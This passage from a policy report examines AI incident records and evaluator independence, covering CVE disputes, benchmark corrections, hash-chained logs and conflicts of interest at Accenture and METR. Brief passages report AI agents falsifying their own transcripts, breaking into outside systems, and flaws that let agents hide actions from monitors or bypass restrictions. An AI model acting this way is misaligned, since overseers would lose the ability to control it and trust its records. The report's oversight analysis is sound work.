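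Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority can reject a published record if it duplicates another or if no flaw exists, but it has to explain why. A disputed record stays published with a "disputed" tag, which can be temporary or indefinite, according to the podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. Programme members have to show the tag and its explanation wherever they display the record.

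The CVE Program (2022) originally gave the authority handling a dispute three business days to acknowledge the complaint and five more to decide, though it could ask for extra time. If the extension went beyond 15 business days, the parties could escalate the dispute. Appeals could go as far as a Council of Roots, whose decisions were final. Many people still found the process a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), and the programme adopted a revised policy in July 2025.

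Under the 2022 policy, the authority responsible for a record made the first decision on a dispute. That authority was often the company that made the software, so a company could judge complaints about its own product, and an outsider would decide only on appeal. An AI network would do better to involve an outsider from the start, because developers will supply many of its records.

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted disputes and rejections in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). The figures date from January 2026:

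| Year in CVE number | All records | Still disputed | Rejected after a dispute | All rejected after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 69 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 108 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 85 |

Only about 0.3% of the 2025 records still had a disputed tag. Beardsley suggested that most records might be sound, or that disputing one might take too much effort. A report covered by SecurityBrief offers some evidence for the second explanation. It found that software maintainers often fix a reported bug rather than contest the record, even when they doubt it is a real vulnerability. An AI network could test both explanations by following the FTC's approach and helping a random sample of the companies in its records to check them.

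A participant on an Openwall mailing list complained in November 2025 that CVE disputes have no nuance and that the damage from a published record is hard to undo. They wanted a separate stage for issues that deserve attention but may not qualify for a full CVE record. For AI incidents, a preliminary record could serve this purpose.

In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed how to handle permanently disputed records (CVE Board, 2025). One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Other members preferred to show both views and let users decide. For AI records, a sensible compromise would be to have reviewers settle facts such as a date or model version, and to show both views when investigators disagree about a cause.

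CVE is weaker at keeping old versions visible. Beardsley had to search a software repository's history to count the rejections, because a CVE record has no obvious history of its own. Rejecting a published record also removes its data, according to ManKier's *cve-reject*, the manual for a tool that manages CVE records. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-6207* (2026) correctly marks one entry as rejected but lists no product or technical details, so readers cannot tell what, if anything, was originally claimed.

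### Backlogs and funding at a central record holder

Many organisations use CVE records through NIST's National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add information such as severity scores. In 2026 NIST admitted that it could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024, and decided to move the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST's Harold Booth said in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

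Analysts have to divide their time between corrections and new entries. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST will re-analyse a modified record only if the change materially affects the information its analysts add. Users can request a new analysis by email, but Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) said it was unclear how quickly NIST would act. NIST's analysis could therefore remain out of date after the CVE record itself has been corrected.

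In April 2025, MITRE warned that federal funding for the CVE list was about to end, and CISA extended MITRE's contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension was for 11 months.

The programme's funding appeared to have become a protected item in CISA's budget by March 2026, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). But people still disagreed about who should run CVE. A CISA official told The Record that private organisations would have conflicts of interest, while several CVE Board members, speaking anonymously, preferred a collaboration with global support.

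A central list lets everyone use the same number for the same flaw. An AI network could keep this advantage and depend less on any one host or funder if several organisations held complete copies of the records and more than one source paid for them. It should also reserve staff time for corrections, since new incidents will usually seem more urgent than old mistakes.

### Old scores after a benchmark changes

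Keeping several copies protects a network from losing its records, but an error corrected in one copy can remain in the others. This can easily happen with evaluation results, which may be revised even when the model has not changed. In January 2026, METR listed a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its March post, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, described a fix that reduced recent models' values by up to 20%. If the full reduction applied to Opus 4.5, its time horizon would fall to 256 minutes, and any copy that wasn't updated would still list 320.

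Anyone who copied METR's January table still has the old figures, and mixing them with new ones can distort a trend. Suppose a fix lowers one model's time horizon from 100 minutes to 80, and a model released four months later scores 160 under the corrected method. The time horizon has doubled in four months, but a reader who compares 160 with the old figure of 100 will calculate a doubling time of about 5.9 months.

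FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, needed a larger correction. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4, the hardest group. The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% on the original set in July 2025 to 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

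The correction cannot explain most of that rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a perfect model could still have scored 58%. But a difference of a few points between an old score and a new one might be due entirely to the change of version. Evaluators who kept the models' answers can re-mark them where only the answer key changed, but they have to run the test again where the question changed.

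OpenAI found a different problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In an audit released in February 2026, it examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, so quoting the 59.4% without mentioning the 138 tasks greatly exaggerates the problem.

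OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks. This can raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct the old scores.

OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark. A developer has an interest in how people judge tests of its own models, so others should check its audits. Under the six-step procedure, an audit would open a dispute, the benchmark's maintainers would answer, and someone else would decide. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on 3 September 2026, more than six months after OpenAI released its audit of that benchmark.

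During such a delay, old scores can spread from a leaderboard to a paper, then to a shared collection and a company's presentation. If each person who copies a score has an 80% chance of also passing on a correction, only about 51% of the copies will have it after three steps. (The 80% is an invented figure.)

A network could improve this by giving each score an identifier, a version number and a copy date. Software could then check a daily list of changed records and flag outdated copies. The network could also require members to display corrections, as CVE does with disputed tags, but screenshots and printed reports would remain uncorrected.

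### Tamper-evident logs

A record holder might also change an old version secretly, perhaps to please a powerful member. A tamper-evident log makes this easier to detect. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so a change to one affects all the hashes after it:

hash of entry = H(previous hash, text of entry)

In a toy version of this, a number stands for the text of each entry. To calculate a new hash, multiply the previous hash by 3, add the new entry's number and keep the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so its calculation starts from 0.

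| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after someone changes entry 1 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 27 | 69 | 72 |
| 3 | 52 | 59 | 68 |

Members who saved the final hash of 59 can recalculate the chain, get 68, and know that something has changed. If they also saved the earlier hashes, they can find the first altered entry. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

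The members' copies are essential because a record holder that controlled the whole log could change entry 1 and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain would still be consistent. The record holder therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to people outside its control. It can correct errors by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, which keeps the earlier version visible.

The log may conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to keep the full record elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. The record holder can then delete the personal data without breaking the chain. As with secret test questions, the holder should add a secret random value to the record before hashing it, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the contents, and delete that value along with the data.

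A tamper-evident log proves that nobody has altered a record since it entered the log, but not that the record was true. For example, some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own transcripts, and a hash chain made afterwards would have preserved the false commands. Operators can reduce this risk by logging each command as it runs, on a separate system that the agent cannot change. Even then, the log cannot reveal an incident that nobody entered.

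## How payment and access can bias evaluators

An evaluation record can be complete and unaltered but still misleading, because the evaluator had a reason to prefer one result. A tie that creates such a reason is a *conflict of interest*. Its effect is often hard to see in a finished report. An evaluator has to choose a harness, set a time limit and decide how to describe an ambiguous transcript, and one who hopes for another contract may slightly favour the developer in each choice without intending to deceive anyone.

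The direction of the bias depends on the test. A developer usually wants a high score on a programming benchmark, which helps sell the model, but a low score on a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator could please the developer on the weapons test by giving up early.

### Routes of influence

The most obvious source of bias is the fee. If a developer pays a fixed amount in advance, it can't take the money back when it dislikes the findings, so the hope of another contract may influence the evaluator more than the current payment. A fee that depends on the result would bias the evaluator much more than a fixed one.

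Access can have a similar effect even without payment. Evaluators need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models or interview its staff, and that work brings them publications, reputation and donations. In October 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Starting small with a new evaluator is sensible, but the prospect of more access also gives SecureBio a reason not to antagonise Anthropic. There is no sign that this has affected its work.

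An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. If a consulting firm earns far more from helping companies use a model than from testing it, a bad result could cost it more than the testing contract.

An evaluator's staff may hope for a job at the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces people who have moved between AI companies, charities and evaluators. One example is the chief executive of Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a philanthropy's AI programme. A past job is weaker evidence of bias than a pending job offer. Past work at a developer may give an evaluator useful knowledge, and some former employees are unusually critical of the company they left. The hope of a future job is harder to deal with because there is nothing to disclose yet.

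An evaluator who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad finding lowers the share price. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the principle that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The issue became more pressing in November, when Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator who owns no shares may still depend on funding from a donor who does.

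A developer that controls publication can limit what readers learn even when the evaluator has reached an honest conclusion. An evaluator who expects the developer to dispute every sentence may also write a milder draft.

Finally, a developer can get favourable reports from entirely honest evaluators by choosing among them. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out their reviews. Suppose three evaluators disagree about a difficult case, and each independently has a 50% chance of judging a model safe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

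1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

A developer that could commission all three evaluators and publish only one report would therefore nearly always have a favourable one to choose. A developer that tries one evaluator a year and keeps the most lenient gets the same result more slowly. These numbers are invented, but the effect can occur even if no one distorts a finding.

### When the deployer pays

Deployers also pay for evaluations, and they may want something different. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example hires an evaluator before letting an agent collect statistics. Its managers have promised to start in January, so they want approval, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient.

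After the agent breaks into the health statistics portal, the insurer hires the same evaluator to find the cause. The insurer would now like the report to blame the model rather than the broad permissions its own staff chose. The client and the fee are the same as before, but the evaluator has a reason to be hard on the developer and easy on the insurer. A deployer might want a poor result even without an incident if it is trying to negotiate a lower price or leave a contract.

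If a deployer paid for the work, readers of the record therefore also need to know when the deployer commissioned it, what decision it was for, and whether the deployer was in a dispute with the developer. If the insurer and the developer each paid for an investigation of the break-in, any conclusions the two reports shared would be more convincing, because the payers wanted different answers.

Losing a deployer as a client hurts an evaluator less than losing a frontier developer, since there are many more deployers. But a deployer can rarely supply the model's weights or training records, so the evaluator may have to ask the developer for them. This gives the developer some influence over a report it did not pay for.

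### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows when a conflict of interest is most dangerous. "Shading" a finding here means making it look better for the client than the evidence supports. It pays financially if:

(fall in chance of renewal) × (value of future work) > (chance of detection) × (loss if detected)

The fall in the chance of renewal is the difference between the client's chance of rehiring the evaluator after a shaded finding and after an honest one. Suppose this difference is 40 percentage points, future work is worth $1.5 million, and the evaluator would lose $2 million in other business if somebody exposed the shading. With a 10% chance of exposure, shading saves the evaluator $600,000 in future work on average and costs it $200,000 in other business. The financial advantage disappears when the chance of exposure reaches 30%, because 0.3 × $2 million is also $600,000.

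All the figures in the next table are invented. They show how the answer changes with the evaluator's circumstances.

| Situation | Average gain from shading | Average loss | Detection rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.4 × $1.5m = $600,000 | 0.1 × $2m = $200,000 | 30% |
| The evaluator only softens one paragraph | 0.05 × $1.5m = $75,000 | 0.01 × $2m = $20,000 | About 4% |
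| The client could also withdraw $5m of other business | 0.4 × $6.5m = $2.6m | 0.1 × $2m = $200,000 | None, since the gain exceeds the whole loss |
| Exposure would cost the evaluator ten contracts of $1.5m each | 0.4 × $1.5m = $600,000 | 0.1 × $15m = $1.5m | 4% |

A small chance of detection is enough to deter an evaluator from softening one paragraph, but softening this slight is very hard to detect. Most shading of results would probably take this form, since a skilled evaluator can defensibly word a result in many ways.

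Other business with the client can make detection almost useless as a deterrent. In the third row, shading would be profitable even if exposure were certain. This case is extreme because it leaves out the possibility that the client would also drop a disgraced evaluator from the $5 million of other work, which would increase the loss.

The last row suggests that an evaluator with many clients has more reason to protect its reputation. Frontier evaluators can't easily find many clients while only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

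The same formula applies to an unpaid evaluator, with the value of future access in place of future fees. Control over publication mainly affects the chance of detection, since readers who can't see the evidence are less likely to notice that the conclusion is too favorable.

The model may be too pessimistic. A developer that wants to convince a regulator gains little from an evaluator known for leniency, so it may prefer to rehire a strict one. Many evaluators also care about getting the right answer. But the model covers only deliberate shading. Evaluators who believe they are being fair do not worry about exposure, so a higher detection rate may do little to correct their unconscious bias.

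### Evidence from bond ratings and drug trials

Bond ratings allow an unusually direct comparison of two ways to pay evaluators. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and they originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued corporate bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers.

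While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose enough to close the gap. The increase was concentrated among bonds with larger expected fees, which gave S&P more to gain from a generous rating, and bonds with weaker credit, whose issuers had more need of one.

This is fairly strong evidence that payment affected the ratings. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy would not easily explain why S&P's ratings moved relative to Moody's. But S&P chose when to change its fees and may have changed its methods around the same time. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, though the pattern across bonds makes an innocent explanation less likely.

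AI evaluators can be biased in much the same way as credit rating agencies, because in both cases the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. But we can't assume the bias is the same size. Rating agencies had many issuers as clients, so losing one mattered less to them than losing a frontier developer would to an AI evaluator. Investors could also compare ratings with later defaults, whereas an evaluator who underestimates the risk of a catastrophe may never be proved wrong. These differences suggest that the bias could be worse in AI, but don't show that it is.

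There is much more data from drug trials, but the study design is weaker. A Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

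Carelessness does not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The sponsors may have influenced the choice of question, the comparison treatment, or the wording of the conclusions, and a standard quality check could miss any of these.

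Nobody randomly assigned sponsors to these studies, and companies may pay for trials of treatments that already look promising, so some of the difference might exist even without bias. We also can't infer much about AI from the exact ratios, because a drug company is trying to show that its product works, while much of AI evaluation is a search for dangerous abilities. But a technically competent AI evaluation can favour its sponsor in the same way, through choices made before the test begins. Earlier examples, such as GPT-6 Astra's two scores, show how much the choice of harness can change a result.

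No published study appears to have measured whether payment biases evaluations of frontier AI models. Reuel and colleagues came closest when they compared evaluation records, but they measured how many test settings developers and outsiders reported, not whether either group's findings were too favourable.

Such a study would probably need more evaluations than exist. Suppose 50% of unpaid evaluations were favourable and payment raised the figure to 63.5%, an effect of the size found in the Cochrane review. Researchers would need about 210 comparable evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use fewer if paid and unpaid evaluators judged the same transcripts, because differences between models would not obscure the effect of payment.

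### Anthropic's paid work with Accenture

The clearest current case of a developer paying its own evaluator began on 18 September 2026. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, so the $1 billion is not a fee from Anthropic to Accenture.

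According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for safety evaluations because the work is important and urgent. The company acknowledges that evaluation should not be funded this way in the long term, and wants the money to come eventually from governments or a pooled fund. No settled system for either exists yet.

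This explanation is partly reasonable. If developers waited for a public fund, their models might go without close outside scrutiny for years. But direct payment was not the only way to begin, because Anthropic was already talking to METR about embedded work that METR would pay for itself. Accenture adds scale, since METR had six people working inside Anthropic in October and a large consultancy could supply many more.

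Accenture's other business with Anthropic may bias it more than the evaluation fee does. *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (Constellation Research, 2025) describes a partnership, announced the previous December, under which Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to encourage companies to use Claude. The two firms also set up an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic presented the partnership as a way to expand Claude's use across large companies. By September, Accenture was Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

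Accenture is therefore Anthropic's evaluator, customer and sales partner. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture's clients might delay projects its consultants were selling. Accenture could lose money this way even if Anthropic welcomed the finding and renewed the evaluation contract.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in a public letter. One of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Based on public information, Accenture would struggle to meet this condition.

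Accenture also has reasons to be honest. It has far more clients than a specialist evaluator, and some of them might leave if it concealed a danger in a product it had recommended. Its evaluation agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so it can work for other developers, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic. But Accenture has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI and might face the same conflict there.

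### METR's unpaid work and its donors

METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models. Developers do give it free tokens and access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs developers to give it access.

METR also says that it takes no money from AI companies' executives, but critics have asked about its donors' investments. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers allegations by the writer Kevin Bass that the value of Anthropic shares linked to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz ultimately helps to fund METR. Protos did not verify Bass's claims.

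Some of the background is better established. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities Bass named, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

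These replies answer the suggestion of private gain but don't completely remove the conflict. A foundation that holds shares can give away more when their price rises, and organisations that hope for its grants may benefit. But nobody has shown that a donor asked METR to change a finding, or that METR's staff considered anyone's shares when they wrote one. METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Any donor's influence on METR would depend partly on how many others contributed to that total.

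Donors' views can also create the opposite bias. People who give to an AI safety group because they fear a catastrophe may find an alarming report more persuasive, and more worth funding, than a reassuring one. An evaluator could face pressure in both directions. The two pressures may not cancel out, and readers would have trouble telling which was stronger.

Personal ties may also bias evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can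 withdraw METR's authority at any time.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has staff write down the full details of such ties and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is a useful question, but METR is answering it about itself. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that supported the companies' environmental inspectors. His comparison is a good argument for caution about the public's trust, but it isn't evidence that any particular evaluation was wrong.

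METR's published findings are some evidence against simple favouritism. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic report on the risk of AI greatly accelerating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. It also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL reported METR's judgement that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" how quickly Anthropic's work was accelerating.

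These findings were awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also given METR much deeper access after the criticism in May, so METR did not lose access by criticizing the company that time. But Anthropic was under unusual public pressure to admit outsiders then, and might tolerate criticism less when that pressure is lower. No one can know whether METR would have been harsher without its ties.

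### How much a developer can keep out of a report

Access and publication rights have changed quickly. When METR's staff first tested GPT-4 and Claude, they worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell the public what they found. They described these tests as pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to call them audits, as *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains. The table compares that early work with arrangements in 2026.

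| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for what METR would call a proper evaluation | The developers, since METR had no right to disclose findings |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
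| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | An internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data over about 11 weeks, and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
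| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |

OpenAI's first embedded evaluators produced a critical report under restrictive terms. From 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the devices they used stayed in the building.

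The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the patches.

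Nothing in this account suggests that the evaluators protected OpenAI, whose staff were able to fix real flaws. But the public could read only a summary, and the evaluators could not tell them whether OpenAI had removed anything from it, so readers could not have known if the worst finding was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

Developers do not always use a right to redact a report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers adjusted some wording and clarified points in response to the company's comments, but changed no conclusions. Readers can see from this disclosure what happened after the first draft, but they can't check whether the veto made that draft more cautious.

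Anthropic used its rights much more heavily in November, when it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

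Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was studying.

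Both concerns are plausible, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic from closer criticism, and an outsider can't tell the motives apart. METR reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with access to all of it might have reached a different estimate. METR's disclosure, which the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot would not have allowed, lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

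### When an evaluator is party to an incident

An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest when its own test goes wrong. Trajectory Labs was running the agents that probed Epoch AI's live website. The company would look better if the cause were an unpredictable model rather than its own instruction never to give up.

Trajectory and Epoch each published an account, which makes the case easier to assess. Epoch could confirm the probes and attempted commands from its own server logs. Only Trajectory could show exactly what it had told the agents and how it had tried to redirect them. A record should therefore give more weight to Epoch's evidence about what reached the website, and treat Trajectory's explanation of the cause as the operator's own account. Epoch also has interests, as the affected party and a fellow evaluator.

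After an incident like OpenAI's at the testing firm Irregular, the developer may prefer to blame the test set-up, because a faulty network setting alarms customers less than a model that ignores its limits. The evaluator would normally want to blame the model, but if most of its income comes from the developer, it may accept more blame than it deserves in order to keep the contract.

The two companies could then agree on an explanation that was convenient for both and wrong. Anthropic first attributed its break-ins partly to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, an explanation that later proved incomplete. There is no evidence that the partner had accepted undue blame, but if agreement between the two companies had counted as independent confirmation, a shared record might have kept only the first explanation.

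An evaluator's part in one incident may also affect how it judges other companies. In October, Anthropic was in early discussions about using Hugging Face as an evaluator. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The break-in could make Hugging Face's staff more alert to weaknesses in Anthropic's controls, but it could also give them a reason to make Anthropic look better than its competitor OpenAI. If Hugging Face takes on the work, its evaluation records should mention the break-in, even though Anthropic had no part in it.

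## Choosing rules and funding that keep evaluators independent

A developer that commissions an evaluation usually picks the evaluator, sets the fee, and decides what the evaluator may examine and what readers can see. Taking away only one of these powers may achieve little. If a charity paid the fee, for example, the developer could still pick the most lenient evaluator and keep the worst findings out of the report.

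### Five ways to pay for an evaluation

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". The table compares five possible models in their usual form.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Main weakness |
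|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Developer | Developer | Developer, by contract | Developer, unless it gives up its veto | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Pooled levy | A third party, perhaps by lot | All developers, through a fund | The fund | The fund | The companies may gain influence over the fund |
| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government | Budgets and political priorities change |
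| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors | Evaluator, as far as its access allows | Both, by negotiation | The evaluator needs the developer's access and the donors' money |
| Insurers or investors | Insurer or investor | Insurer or investor | Insurer or investor | Insurer or investor, often in private | They care mainly about their own losses |

Direct payment is the quickest to arrange, and Anthropic chose it for its work with Accenture. But it lets the developer decide whether an evaluation happens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the members themselves judge what is appropriate.

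Under a pooled levy, developers pay into a common fund, so no evaluator is paid directly by the developer it evaluates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first money. This could start quickly, but a company that supplied a large share of a voluntary fund could threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The Forum also belongs to the companies under evaluation, so a separate body should choose the evaluators.

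Giving a developer even a small say in who evaluates it can bring back the pressure to soften findings. Suppose four evaluators are qualified and the fund picks one by lot each year. Each has a 25% chance of next year's contract, whatever it found this year. If the developer can reject one name, a harsh evaluator's chance may fall to zero, while each of the other three has a 33% chance. If the contract is worth $1.5 million, avoiding rejection is worth about $500,000 on average, close to the $600,000 that an evaluator stood to gain from shading a finding in the earlier example. All these figures are invented. A developer should therefore have to give a reason for any objection, such as a security problem, and somebody else should decide whether the reason is good enough.

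Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on the developer's money, but they can still face other conflicts of interest. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world may not welcome an alarming report about one of them. CNBC reported in October 2026 that Donald Trump was unwilling to impede the industry's growth. Public money is also short, as Lee and Hedlin's comparison of the US and British testing budgets showed.

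Donations have filled part of the gap, but Tech Policy Press calls them unpredictable and insufficient. They can work for a respected evaluator such as METR, which refuses fees but still depends on developers for access.

Insurers and investors have a financial reason to want accurate evaluations, because they lose money if a product is more dangerous than they thought. Evidence from finance gives some support for having them pay the evaluators. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

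But an insurer has little reason to pay for tests of damage beyond what its policy covers. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an accident does $2 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2.5% of the loss. It may also keep the results secret, since publishing them would help rival insurers that paid nothing for the tests.

### What happened in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paying inspectors differently comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and many choose and pay a private firm to do it. The scheme had safeguards from the start. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for filing a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

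The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking every measurement they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They studied 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly placing 233 in the new system and leaving 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

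- **Random assignment:** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **A central pool:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor.
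- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest earned 40,000.

To compare the two systems, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old one. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit, often by a small margin that was unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

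Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, because the same firms behaved differently under each system. It also suggests that higher income alone did not make them more honest.

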